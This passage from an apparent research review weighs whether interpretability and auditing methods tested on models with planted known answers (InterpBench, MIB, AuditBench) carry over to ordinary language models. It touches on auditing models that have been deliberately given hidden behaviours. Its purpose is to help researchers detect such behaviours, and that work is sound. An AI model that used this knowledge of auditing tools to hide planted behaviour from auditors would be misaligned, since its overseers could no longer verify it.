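Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, because a method that fails there should also fail on a large language model. That inference holds only if the method failed because the problem was hard. Plain EAP may have failed because the training left the gradients very small, which may not be true of a language model. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should check that the training used to plant the known answer did not cause the failure.

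Some results have held up in every setting where researchers tested them. EAP with integrated gradients did well on both sets of planted circuits and on the ordinary models in MIB, at least for indirect objects. Torrielli and colleagues found written confidence useless on all four oracles, and they cite studies with the same result on ordinary language models.

There is less evidence for most instruments. The circuit finders in MIB are the only methods here that researchers have run on both a model with a planted answer and ordinary models, and their scores changed with the model. For auditing tools and oracles, researchers have only compared models with planted answers to each other. AuditBench's results changed with the method of planting, which is a reason to expect further changes in models where nobody planted anything.

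A researcher can partly test whether results carry over to ordinary models by treating the method of planting the known answer as a source of variation, like the choice of scorer model. If several instruments rank in the same order under every method, that ranking is less likely to be a product of the planting. But if all the methods leave similar traces, the ranking could hold on every planted model and still differ on an ordinary one.
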